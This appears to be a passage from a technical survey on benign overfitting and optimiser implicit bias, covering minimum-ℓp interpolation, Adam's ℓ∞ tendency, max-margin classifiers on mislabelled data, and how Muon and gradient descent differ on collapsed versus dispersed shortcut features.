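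With several training examples, an optimiser may not reach the fit that is smallest in its matching norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* gives a regression problem with two examples in which steepest descent under the ℓ4/3 norm ends at a fit that depends on the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, it does not reach the fit with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm. Boosting with tiny steps reaches the smallest ℓ1 fit if no weight of the best fit under an ℓ1 limit reverses direction as the limit gradually increases. Otherwise it can stop at a fit with a larger ℓ1 norm.

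Mirror descent, which applies each gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights, behaves more predictably. For any p above 1 and up to 2, a version of it started at zero converges to exactly the minimum-ℓp-norm interpolator with any step size that lets it fit the data perfectly in the limit.

Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε. While the gradients are much larger than ε, the division cancels their size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate η at each step. Adam then acts much like sign descent and favours solutions with a small ℓ∞ norm.

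### The condition for p above 1

Barzilai and Shamir split the inputs into a small signal block S, which contains all the nonzero true weights, and a large noise-fitting block N, whose features all have variance s². The features are independent of one another, and extreme values of the features and of the label noise are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The dual exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is 2 for ℓ2, 1 for ℓ∞ and 3 for p = 1.5. For any fixed p above 1, including ∞, overfitting is benign if the signal block has an effective rank far below n and

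s²·|N|^(2/q)·|S|^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ |N|^min(2/q, 1)

Here ≪ means "far below", in the sense that the ratio goes to zero as n grows, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors.

As in the Euclidean case, the left inequality keeps the fit from losing the signal, and the right one ensures that the fit spreads the noise over enough features. For p = 2 they reduce to the earlier conditions on the total tail variance and the number of tail directions.

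The table works out the limits for n = 1,000 examples, |S| = 10 signal features and |N| = 1,000,000 noise-fitting features.

| Norm | Dual exponent q | s² must be far below | n must be far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.2 | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| p = 1.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| p = 2 | 2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| p = ∞ | 1 | 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 |

A larger p sharply lowers the maximum variance allowed in the noise-fitting block. A smaller p raises that maximum but requires many more features. With p = 1.2, a thousand examples would need far more than a billion features.

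The long-tailed data set of the previous section, with s² = 0.00001, meets the ℓ2 condition with a factor of 100 to spare, but its s² is 10,000 times too large for the ℓ∞ condition, which is enough to ruin the minimum-ℓ∞ fit. For normally distributed inputs, the noise-fitting block can match any set of residuals using weights no larger than about 0.0125 times the residuals' root-mean-square size. Suppose the label noise has variance 1 and the ten true weights are 0.3 each. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest weight, so the minimum-ℓ∞ fit raises the signal weights only to the level of the others, about 0.017. The model therefore misses most of the signal, and its excess risk is about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a model that always predicts zero and about 0.011 for the minimum-ℓ2 fit.

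These limits are orders of magnitude because the theorem's constants are unspecified. Its risk bound also contains the fourth root of roughly (effective rank of S + log n)/n, which is still about 0.4 in this example. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying the data on which overfitting becomes harmless as n grows than for estimating the error at a given n.

For norms other than ℓ2, the inequalities are sufficient for benign overfitting, but no one has shown them to be necessary. For p of 2 or more, they match the conditions that Koehler and colleagues derived for normally distributed inputs, without settling whether those conditions are necessary. For p between 1 and 2, the inequalities are stricter than they need to be, at least for normal inputs. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) studies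 inputs whose features all have variance 1, with a single nonzero true weight. When s² = 1 and p is below 2, the inequalities require n to be both far above and far below |N|^(2/q), so no such data set satisfies them. Yet the paper proves that with d = n² the excess risk of the minimum-ℓp fit shrinks like n^(3p − 4), up to logarithmic factors, for p between 1 and 4/3. At p = 1.2 that is n^(−0.4), and at p = 1.1 it is n^(−0.7). On the same data, the minimum-ℓ2 fit never learns the signal, and the error of the minimum-ℓ1 fit falls only logarithmically.

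Their explanation is a trade-off. A norm close to ℓ1 favours fits with few large weights, which helps to find a signal that sits in one feature but also concentrates the fitted noise on few features. The Euclidean norm spreads both the noise and the signal thinly. A norm in between can find the signal and spread the noise reasonably well. They also study the maximum-margin classifier under the same norms, and find that intermediate values of p give fast rates in classification too.

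### Why the dual problem is nearly Euclidean

The smallest-norm fit has an explicit formula for the Euclidean norm but generally not for other norms. Barzilai and Shamir therefore use the two-step approach already used for ℓ2. They fix the weights on the signal block, then find the smallest-norm weights on the noise-fitting block that fit the remaining errors z on the n training labels.

1. By convex duality, the smallest ℓp norm that achieves this equals the largest value of z₁a₁ + … + z_na_n over all lists a of n numbers that meet one constraint. The constraint is that the ℓq norm of X_Nᵀa is at most 1, where X_N holds the noise-fitting features of the training examples.
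2. Each entry of X_Nᵀa is a weighted sum of n independent feature values. If the features are normal, each entry is normal with standard deviation s‖a‖₂, whatever direction a points in.
3. The ℓq norm combines |N| such entries. With very many of them the fluctuations average out, and the norm is close to κ‖a‖₂, where κ is of the order s·|N|^(1/q).
4. The constraint therefore confines a to something very close to an ordinary ball of radius 1/κ. The largest value over that ball is ‖z‖₂/κ.

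The norm of the weights needed to fit the leftover errors thus depends on the errors' Euclidean length, even though the model minimises a different norm. When n is far above κ², this norm dominates that of the signal weights, and the minimisation becomes approximately ordinary least squares on the signal block. The noise-fitting weights then have an ℓp norm of about σ√n/κ and contribute a term of order σ²·n/|N|^min(2/q, 1) to the prediction error.

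Without normal features, step 2 still holds approximately by the central limit theorem, provided no single entry of a dominates the sum. The best a might have such an entry, so the proof removes all entries of a that exceed about n^(−1/4) and shows that the value hardly changes, because the label noise spreads the leftover errors over many examples. A nearly optimal a with no dominant entry is enough for the rest of the argument.

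### The ℓ1 norm with normally distributed inputs

For p = 1 the dual exponent is infinite, and the ℓ∞ norm of X_Nᵀa depends only on its largest entry, so the averaging in step 3 cannot be used. The result still holds for normal inputs. Koehler and colleagues first proved this for a few signal features plus d weak "junk" features, with d growing faster than exponentially in n.

Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, reduced the required dimension to realistic sizes. For independent standard normal features and a sparse signal (one with few nonzero true weights), they prove that the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ1 fit is σ²/log(d/n), with an error that becomes negligible as d/n grows. The dimension must exceed n by a factor of order log²n but may not grow exponentially. The result refuted a conjecture that the minimum-ℓ1 fit never overfits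 benignly in this setting.

The convergence is very slow. With n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, the formula gives 0.14σ², and halving this with the same n takes a billion features. With a million features, noise adds only about 0.001σ² to the error of the minimum-ℓ2 fit, but that fit loses the signal. When the labels have no noise, the minimum-ℓ1 fit recovers a sparse signal exactly.

*When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (Su, Li and Liu, 2026) attributes the slow rate to how boosting distributes the noise among the weights. ℓ2-boosting is boosting with squared error, and the paper identifies its limit under complete training with the minimum-ℓ1 fit, which has at most n nonzero weights. In the pure-noise problem, a feature receives weight only if an associated normal variable exceeds a threshold in absolute value, and about n of the d features pass. With n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, the threshold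 is about 3.3 standard deviations, and roughly a thousand weights fit noise that the minimum-ℓ2 fit would spread over a million.

They extend the analysis to data with a few strong features, which carry a sparse signal, and r weak features of equal variance. The k strong features add an excess risk of order σ²·k/n, and the weak ones add a dominant term of order σ²/log(r/n). Su and colleagues describe this logarithmic rate as a failure of benign overfitting "at the linear rate". Overfitting is still benign when r/n grows without limit, though the excess risk falls slowly, and it is tempered if r/n stays fixed. The theorems are about the minimum-ℓ1 fit, so they apply to boosting only on data where boosting reaches that fit.

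Stopping early avoids the problem. In this idealised version of boosting, the largest correlation between any feature and the remaining errors never rises. Su and colleagues stop once it falls to twice the level that pure noise would produce, a threshold of about 0.33σ for a million features and a thousand examples. If the stopped weights and the true weights have ℓ1 norms within a constant factor of each other, the prediction error on the training inputs shrinks at the best possible rate for signals with a bounded ℓ1 norm. Su and colleagues do not prove that the stopped weights meet this condition. The stopped model also does not interpolate the training data, so this result does not show whether overfitting can be benign.

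### The counterexample with random signs

The positive results for ℓ1 assume normal inputs, and Barzilai and Shamir show that they can fail without this assumption. In their counterexample, all true weights are zero. The signal feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every other feature is +s or −s with equal probability, for some s below 1. These Rademacher features are bounded and independent, and they meet every assumption of the theorem for p above 1. If d exceeds 2n·2ⁿ, there is a noise distribution with variance σ² for which, with probability at least 1/5, every minimum-ℓ1 fit has an excess risk of at least σ²·log n/9. This lower bound grows with n. With normal inputs of the same variances and dimension, overfitting is benign.

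The number of features explains the difference. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs across n training examples, and with this many features every pattern very probably occurs. The smallest norm of the weak-feature weights that fit the leftover errors is then the largest single error divided by s. With normally distributed inputs, it would be proportional to the Euclidean length of the errors. The minimum-norm fit therefore has the signal weight that minimises the largest error.

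The signal weight ends up halfway between the largest and smallest products of a training label and that example's signal feature. If these products range from −1 to 4, the weight is 1.5 and adds 2.25 to the excess risk, although the products may average almost zero and least squares would return that average. A single outlier shifts the midpoint by half its size, however many ordinary examples there are. Noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's can still reach a size of order σ√(log n) about once in n examples, and squaring half of that gives a risk of order σ²·log n.

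The counterexample requires more than 20,480 features for ten examples and about 10³² for a hundred. At moderate sizes the evidence is more encouraging. In simulations with 400 examples, Wang and colleagues found that results for Rademacher, log-normal and normal features all closely followed the curve σ²/log(d/n). The counterexample rules out a general ℓ1 theorem under these assumptions, but it does not show that the fit is harmful when d is, say, n². Dependence between features may matter more in practice. In an illustration with 75 examples and 2,000 cosine features computed from one number, Barzilai and Shamir found the minimum-ℓ1 fit clearly worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fits.

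### How well the ℓ∞ norm describes Adam

The proofs that link Adam to the ℓ∞ norm mostly concern classification. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for logistic regression on linearly separable data, Adam with ε set to zero converges to the classifier with the largest margin when the weights are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

With a positive ε, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls and ε comes to dominate the denominator. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes when every step uses all the training data and the step size decays like t^(−c), with c between 1/3 and 1. The updates become proportional to the gradient after about (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−c)) steps. For c = 1/2 and PyTorch's default ε = 10⁻⁸, that is about 340 steps, up to a constant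 factor. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest ℓ∞ margin. The number of steps needed to get close to the largest Euclidean margin grows like a power of 1/ε, or exponentially if c = 1.

The delay arises because the weight vector is already long when the updates change, so turning it takes a lot of movement, and small gradients move it slowly. With a small ε, training will often end while the ℓ∞ description still holds. Fan and Szepesvári add that the later drift towards the Euclidean solution can raise or lower the test error, depending on the data.

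Batch size can also change which norm an optimiser favours. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes data sets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the maximum Euclidean margin instead of the ℓ∞ one. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, still favours the ℓ∞ margin at any batch size. Networks almost always train on small batches, so the full-batch theorems may not describe their training.

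In regression, Adam favours no single norm, as the example with input (2, 1) and label 5 shows. In a simplified Adam without averaging, each weight's step is η·g/(|g| + ε), where g is its gradient entry. While the error is large compared with ε, the weights grow equally, as in sign descent. Once the error is small, they grow in the ratio 2 to 1, as in gradient descent. With very small steps, training ends at (1.67, 1.67) for ε = 10⁻⁸, at (1.77, 1.45) for ε = 1 and at (1.93, 1.14) for ε = 10. With ε = 10, raising η to 2 moves the end point to (1.91, 1.19).

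In *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) prove that the step size can affect the end point in this way for a related rule, and observe it numerically for a simplified Adam. Rules that rescale the whole gradient by one number, such as gradient clipping, still reach the same fit as gradient descent. For the broader class, they show that the final weights from a zero start have a norm at most a constant factor larger than that of the minimum-norm interpolator. This is too weak to guarantee benign overfitting, because the norm bound of Koehler and colleagues only limits the test error to about 4σ² for a fit with twice the minimum norm.

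## Linear classifiers trained on mislabelled data

A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx for each input and predicts the label, +1 or −1, that matches the sign of the score. To interpolate, it only needs to give every training score the same sign as its label. Much of the regression theory carries over, because in high dimension the classifier that gradient descent approaches is often the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels.

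### Two clouds of points

Most of the theory uses one data model. Each example belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability, and its input is

x = yμ + z

The signal vector μ is the same for every example, and the noise z has mean zero and is drawn separately for each one. The inputs therefore form two clouds centred at +μ and −μ. A fraction δ < 1/2 of the training labels have the wrong sign.

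Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1 in every direction. The score of a new input from class +1 then has mean wᵀμ and standard deviation ‖w‖, so the classifier misclassifies it with probability Φ(−t), where t = wᵀμ/‖w‖ and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The error rate is 16% at t = 1 and 0.13% at t = 3. For noise with a general covariance matrix Σ, *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) replaces ‖w‖ in this ratio with √(wᵀΣw). If test labels are also flipped with probability δ, the total error is δ + (1 − 2δ)Φ(−t). Overfitting is benign if t grows without limit as n grows.

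### Why gradient descent approaches the maximum margin

The margin of a training example is its label times its score, so a positive margin means the model fits the label. The logistic loss of an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as m grows but never reaches zero. Each gradient step adds to w a weighted sum of the signed inputs (label times input), and the weight of an example is roughly e^(−m) once its margin is large.

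1. At w = 0 all examples have equal weight, so the first step moves w to a multiple of the average signed input.
2. If some w separates the data, a longer w in the same direction has a lower loss, so the weights grow without end.
3. As they grow, the example weights spread apart. With signed inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1) and w = (s, 0), the margins are s and 3s. At s = 1 the second example has 18% of the first one's weight, and at s = 5 it has 0.005%.
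4. In the end only the examples with the smallest margin still move w, so its direction becomes a positive combination of those examples alone.

The last property characterises the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its support vectors are the examples with a margin of exactly 1. In the small example, the maximum-margin classifier is (1, 0), and only the first input is a support vector. Soudry and colleagues proved the general result in 2018 for gradient descent with a small enough step size, and *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) builds on it.

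### When every training point is a support vector

The maximum-margin classifier has no closed-form solution, which makes its test error hard to calculate, but the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels does. This interpolator is the shortest weight vector w that gives every example a margin of exactly 1, so the two classifiers are the same when every training point is a support vector.

In high dimension this is the normal case. Take n = 100 examples in d = 1,000,000 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in every direction and 10% of the labels wrong. Each noise vector has a squared length of about 1,000,000, and two of them have a dot product of about 1,000, so they are nearly perpendicular. The two-step argument from regression then applies. Let c be the score that w gives to the signal μ itself. Producing it costs a squared length of c²/‖μ‖². A correctly labelled example still needs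 1 − c to reach a margin of 1, and a mislabelled one needs 1 + c, because the signal pushes it the wrong way. Each example's own noise vector can supply what is missing, at a cost of the missing amount squared over d. The interpolator minimises the total,

c²/‖μ‖² + n[(1 − δ)(1 − c)² + δ(1 + c)²]/d

and the solution is

c = (1 − 2δ) · n‖μ‖²/(d + n‖μ‖²)

This c is always below 1, so every example, mislabelled or not, still needs a push towards its own label. Raising any margin above 1 would take a bigger push and a longer w, so the maximum-margin classifier keeps every margin at exactly 1, even though larger ones are allowed, and every point is a support vector. Tsigler and colleagues call this "support proliferation", a term from earlier work.

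The argument fails if the neglected overlaps are larger than the pushes. With flipped labels, a correctly labelled input needs a push of at least 2δ (0.2 in the example), while the noise vectors of the other 99 inputs change its margin by only about 0.01. With clean labels, the push is d/(d + n‖μ‖²), which shrinks as the signal gets stronger. The overlap between μ and an input's own noise changes the margin by up to about 1/‖μ‖, so the push is safely larger only while ‖μ‖ is well below d/n. Beyond that point, some inputs have margins above 1 and the two classifiers differ, although a few wrong labels keep them equal.

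### How strong the signal must be

The formula for c also gives the test error. The minimised total is the squared length of w, so t is c divided by the square root of that total. The table gives the results for the same 100 examples in a million dimensions, assuming the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular.

| Signal length ‖μ‖ | c, with 10% of labels flipped | t, with 10% flipped | Error on new inputs, with 10% flipped | t, with clean labels |
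|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 42% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.79 | 21% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.031 | 3.1 | 0.09% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 49 | almost 0 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 131 | almost 0 | 995 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 133 | almost 0 | 10,000 |

The classifier goes from poor to nearly perfect as the length of μ grows from 10 to 20. When the signal is this weak, w is nearly proportional to the sum of the signed inputs. That sum contains a net (1 − 2δ)n copies of μ, plus n noise vectors with random signs, which add up to a vector of length about √(nd). On a new input, the signal contributes (1 − 2δ)n‖μ‖² to the score and the noise contributes about √(nd). The signal outweighs the noise if ‖μ‖ is far above (d/n)^(1/4), which equals 10 in the example.

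Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this is the boundary for normally distributed noise, possibly with a random overall scale for each input. If that scale is bounded and d is far above n², overfitting is benign when ‖μ‖ ≫ (d/n)^(1/4), and provably not benign when ‖μ‖ is at most of that order. They also prove that, up to constants that depend on the noise, 1/t² equals

(δn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴))/(1 − 2δ)²

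For weak signals the last term dominates, with or without flipped labels. Above about ‖μ‖ = √(d/n), which is 100 in the example, 1/‖μ‖² dominates if the labels are clean, and t keeps growing with the signal. With flipped labels, the term δn/d, which does not depend on the signal, limits t to 133 in the table. Only a higher ratio d/n can raise this limit.

The ceiling exists because w has to separate mislabelled points from the rest of their own cloud. A stronger signal moves those points further from the side that matches their labels, so w has to turn away from μ to fit them. At ‖μ‖ = 10,000 the angle between w and μ is more than 89 degrees. The classifier still gets almost every new input right, because a random noise vector has length 1,000 but a component of only about 1 along any one direction. A separating surface 133 units from the centre of a cloud therefore leaves nearly the whole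 cloud on the correct side.

### Conditions on the data

Earlier theorems were more limited. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2020) proved benign overfitting with flipped labels when the noise has nearly equal variance in all directions and the signal satisfies ‖μ‖² ≪ d/n, which in the example means a signal much shorter than 100. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) allowed unequal variances and stronger signals, but only with clean labels. Both papers assumed noise whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's.

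Hashimoto and colleagues drop that assumption and treat flipped labels at every signal strength. They assume only slightly more than finite variance for the noise entries. The inputs can differ greatly in length, because the proof requires the noise vectors to be nearly perpendicular but not equally long. Weaker assumptions raise the required dimension. If each entry has a bounded fourth moment and the inputs have similar lengths, their sufficient condition for equal variances is that d is at least of order n³, compared with n² for normal noise. With unequal variances, tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖_F replaces √d, where tr(Σ) is the total variance and ‖Σ‖_F² is the sum of the squared variances. The square of this ratio is R_0, the effective rank of the whole spectrum.

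All these results require the whole data distribution to have a high effective rank, which rules out a few dominant directions. Tsigler and colleagues allow such directions, as the regression theory does. With no ridge penalty and normal noise, they need a k much smaller than n for which

T_k > C(nλₖ₊₁ + √(n(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)))

where T_k is the total variance beyond the k strongest directions and C is a large constant. Dividing by λₖ₊₁, or by the square root, shows that the condition requires both r_k and R_k to be much larger than n. These are the two effective ranks from regression.

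Their bounds are for the minimum-norm interpolator and ridge regression on the ±1 labels, not for the maximum-margin classifier, which can differ from them when there are dominant directions. Tsigler and colleagues recount a 2022 result by Shamir that the maximum-margin classifier in effect minimises the hinge loss, which penalises only margins below 1, on the strong directions, while the interpolator minimises the squared error.

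With clean labels, the interpolator's weights behave like a noise term plus (Σ + (T_k/n)I)⁻¹μ, so the tail again acts as a ridge penalty. Compared with the best possible classifier, Σ⁻¹μ, the interpolator transforms μ correctly in the strong directions but leaves it untransformed in the tail. Adding an explicit penalty brings no significant gain with clean labels once the effective-rank condition holds. With flipped labels and a very strong signal, Tsigler and colleagues find that the conditions for benign overfitting are exactly those that make the noise part of the regression error vanish. For that case they prove a guarantee on the classifier's performance, but no matching limit on how well it can do.

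### Why a sign is easier than a value

When the signal is weak, classification is much easier than regression. In the table's third row, where ‖μ‖ is 20, the classifier gives new inputs from class +1 a mean score of about 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.010. These scores are poor predictions of the label's value, which is 1. Their mean squared error is 0.94, while always predicting zero would give 1. Yet 99.9% of the scores have the right sign. The same weights give every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1, about 30 times larger in magnitude.

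Regression generalises well only if the fitted noise is small compared with the label, whereas in classification the noise only has to be small compared with the signal's contribution to the prediction, however small that is. Classification error also falls much faster as the noise shrinks. Suppose the signal is very strong, 10% of the labels are flipped and d = 20n. The noise fitted by the minimum-norm solution adds a variance of about 0.019 to each prediction, and in regression this excess error remains however large n becomes with d/n fixed. In classification, the ratio t of the signal's contribution to the noise's standard deviation is about 5.8, which gives roughly three errors in a billion predictions. Overfitting is therefore tempered in both cases, but its effect on the classifier is too small to notice.

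The location of the signal μ also matters less than in regression, where the fit barely learns the part of the true weights that lies in the weak directions (the tail). Tsigler and colleagues prove bounds for classification that allow arbitrarily high accuracy even when μ lies entirely in the tail, and they point out that naively transferring the regression result would wrongly predict a high error. In regression, a training example reveals the true weights only through one label, whereas in classification every input contains a full copy of μ, and the copies add up when the optimiser sums the signed inputs.

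### Muon and matrix-shaped inputs

Changing the optimiser can change the classifier, and on matrix-shaped data the result can be much better or much worse. Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the fact that neural network layers store their weights as matrices. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each a column vector times a row vector, both of length 1, multiplied by a positive number called a singular value. Idealised Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1 before each step. A diagonal gradient with entries 2 and 1 becomes one with entries 1 and 1, so the weaker piece grows as fast as the stronger one.

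This step lowers the loss fastest among steps with the same spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Gradient descent does the same for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Accordingly, gradient descent approaches the largest margin in the Frobenius norm, and Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that idealised Muon approaches the largest margin in the spectral norm. But many matrices can share the largest spectral margin. If the only signed input has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, a diagonal W with entries 1 and b achieves this margin for any b between −1 and 1. The margin alone therefore doesn't determine the test error.

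In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) work out which of these solutions idealised Muon reaches. They track each example's share of the total loss. On their data, these shares converge to limits that determine the direction of the weights.

Their inputs are d × d matrices X = yS + Z. The signal S is common to all examples, and Z is a "shortcut" peculiar to one example, which lets a model memorise its label but has no value for predicting others. Each shortcut is a·uvᵀ, where a is its strength, and u and v are random unit vectors perpendicular to the signal's directions. D is the number of dimensions left for the shortcuts, d minus the rank of S. Braun and colleagues compare two arrangements:

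- Collapsed shortcuts all have the same v. Their motivating example is a set of images that each have one altered pixel, always in the same column.
- Dispersed shortcuts each have their own random v, as if the altered pixel could be anywhere.

The shortcuts are equally strong in both arrangements but overlap by different amounts. The dot product of two shortcuts is typically about a²/√D if they are collapsed and a²/D if they are dispersed. With D = 100,000, these are 0.3% and 0.001% of a shortcut's squared length.

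### The ranking reverses

Braun and colleagues ran gradient descent and idealised Muon on 100 examples with D = 100,000, a flip rate of 0.45, a rank-one signal with singular value 1, and shortcuts of strength 125. Both optimisers fitted every training label after one step and then continued for 300,000 steps. With collapsed shortcuts, Muon ended up nearly perfect on new inputs, while gradient descent stayed close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts and every other setting unchanged, gradient descent did much better than Muon.

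For gradient descent, the earlier formula for c explains the result if a² replaces d and the Frobenius norm of S replaces ‖μ‖. This gives c = 0.1 · 100/(15,625 + 100), or about 0.0006. The memorised shortcuts change the score of a new input by about √(n/D) = 0.03 if they are collapsed, which is much larger than the signal, and by about √n/D = 0.0001 if they are dispersed, which is smaller than the signal.

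Muon's first step shows why it handles collapsed shortcuts well. At zero weights, the signal has a singular value of about 0.1 in the gradient, because 55 labels are correct and 45 are wrong. The collapsed shortcuts all point along the same v, so they form one rank-one piece with a singular value of about 12.5. Muon sets both singular values to 1, which strengthens the signal 125-fold relative to the shortcuts. On a new input, the signal then scores 1 and the shortcut piece adds a disturbance of about a/√D = 0.4.

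The dispersed shortcuts instead form about 100 separate pieces, and Muon keeps enlarging all of them. The effect is easiest to see if the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular:

1. Each step adds η to the coefficient of every shortcut, because each one is a separate singular direction. All training margins grow together, whether the label is right or wrong.
2. The signal's coefficient b raises the margins of correctly labelled examples and lowers those of mislabelled ones. As b grows, the mislabelled examples have an ever larger share of the loss.
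3. At b = ½·ln(55/45) = 0.10 the two groups pull equally hard on the signal. Beyond that point the gradient reverses, and Muon, which uses only the sign of the signal's gradient, takes a full step back.
4. So b hovers around 0.10, while the shortcuts' coefficients reach about 470 by the end of the run. The signal's share of the weights shrinks towards zero, and the test error approaches 50%.

Gradient descent avoids this because its step is proportional to the gradient, so a small, steady excess in the gradient from the correctly labelled examples is enough for the signal to grow in fixed proportion to the shortcuts.

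Random dispersed shortcuts overlap very slightly, and this rescues a little of the signal. Braun and colleagues prove that the signal's coefficient, relative to the shortcuts', then tends to approximately

(1 − 2δ)(1 + 4δ(1 − δ))/8 · an/(sD)

where s is the sum of the singular values of S. The disturbance on a new input is of order a√n/D, so a and D cancel and t is roughly √n times a factor that depends only on δ. At a flip rate of 0.45 that factor is 0.025, so with 100 examples t is only 0.25. With a flip rate of 0.1 and 1,000 examples it would be 4.3.

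The next table shows the percentages these leading-order formulas give for the simulation's settings. They are estimates, but they agree with the pattern that Braun and colleagues observed.

| Estimated test error | Gradient descent, long training | Idealised Muon, one step | Idealised Muon, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed shortcuts | 49% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Dispersed shortcuts | almost 0 | almost 0 | 40% |

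The simulation is a harsh test because it uses only 100 examples and a flip rate of 0.45. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones in about 13% of samples, and any method that learns the majority pattern then learns it backwards. The theorem for dispersed shortcuts also requires the fifth power of log n to be small compared with n. At n = 100 that power is about 2,000, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

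The table shows how far the reversal extends. It gives the order of the test error after long training for a rank-one signal of size 1, omitting the constants in the exponents.

| Shortcut strength a² | Collapsed: gradient descent | Collapsed: Muon | Dispersed: gradient descent | Dispersed: Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n to √(nD) | e^(−Dn/a⁴) | e^(−D/a²) | e^(−Dn/a²) | e^(−n) |
| √(nD) to D | chance | e^(−D/a²) | e^(−Dn/a²) | e^(−n) |
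| D to D√n | chance | chance | e^(−D²n/a⁴) | e^(−n) |
| above D√n | chance | chance | chance | e^(−n) |

The simulation, with a² = 15,625, falls in the second row. Gradient descent beats Muon on dispersed shortcuts only when a² is below D. Above that, gradient descent's error grows with the strength of the shortcuts while Muon's does not, provided that a is well below D/n, as the proof requires. On collapsed data, Muon is at least as good as gradient descent at every shortcut strength, by these rates.

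### One step can beat many

In the dispersed case, idealised Muon predicts far better after one step than after 300,000, although it fits every training label at both points. Braun and colleagues prove this in general. After one step on dispersed shortcuts, Muon fits all the labels if a is above 2s and D is at least a constant multiple of n, and it predicts well as long as a is far below sD/√n. The range is narrower on collapsed shortcuts, where one step is guaranteed to fit the labels if a is above 2s√n, and a must be far below s√D for Muon to predict well.

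One step also needs enough examples for the correct labels to have a reliable majority. For dispersed shortcuts, the theorem requires at least 2·ln(4/p)/(1 − 2δ)² examples, where δ is the flip rate and p is the accepted probability of failure. With δ = 0.45 and p = 0.1, that is about 740 examples.

In further simulations, stopping Muon at an intermediate time preserved its good predictions over a much wider range of arrangements between collapsed and dispersed, while stopping gradient descent early hardly changed its test error. For Muon, whether overfitting is benign or harmful therefore depends on how long training continues after the model has fitted every label. When the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular, the length of training determines whether the classifier is nearly perfect or useless. With random dispersed shortcuts, long training still leads to benign overfitting as n grows,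 but the error falls more slowly than after one step.

### Whether practical Muon keeps this bias

Setting every singular value to exactly 1 takes a lot of computation for large matrices, so practical Muon approximates it. It divides the gradient G by ‖G‖_F + ε, with ε = 10⁻⁷ to avoid division by zero, and then applies the polynomial 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ five times to each singular value s. This moves the singular values close to 1.

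Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that this approximation changes where training ends. On linearly separable data, with a small enough constant step size, practical Muon approaches the largest Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does, because ε eventually dominates the denominator, as it does in Adam. The singular values that enter the polynomial are then tiny, and each application of the polynomial multiplies them by about 3.4445. Five applications multiply them by about 485, so the update becomes 485/ε times the gradient, which is gradient descent with a very large step. The remaining differences between the two paths add up to a finite amount, while the weights grow without limit like log t, where t counts the steps, so both paths end up pointing in the same direction.

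The stabiliser ε restores gradient descent's bias, but removing it doesn't produce the bias of idealised Muon. Suppose the only signed input is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent reaches weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and idealised Muon in the ratio 1 to 1. With ε = 0, five applications of the polynomial give a ratio of about 0.62 to 1, which maximises neither margin, because the polynomial's output oscillates around 1. A cubic polynomial, 1.5s − 0.5s³, does converge to 1, and Wu and colleagues use it to recover the spectral bias by increasing the number of applications during training. Their schedule reaches 63 applications per step after 300,000 steps. They leave open whether any such schedule works for the usual polynomial with a fixed ε.

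It is less clear how soon the switch matters in practice. For the logistic loss and inputs of Frobenius norm 1, the theorem covers only step sizes up to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. In simulations with a much larger step size of 0.05, the weights still drifted to gradient descent's solution, and they did so sooner for larger ε.

The data of Braun and colleagues are separable, so the theorem applies to them. In the limit, practical Muon would do badly on collapsed shortcuts and well on dispersed ones, just like gradient descent, but it would take a very long time to reach that limit. In their simulation, each idealised step adds about 0.6 to every training margin on dispersed shortcuts, so the gradient would fall far below 10⁻⁷ within a few dozen steps. After that, the weights grow only logarithmically and their direction hardly changes. By this rough calculation, practical Muon would stay for a long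 time near the solution of a short idealised run, which predicts well on both arrangements. No one has checked this on networks, and Wu and colleagues prove their result only for linear models trained on the full dataset at every step.

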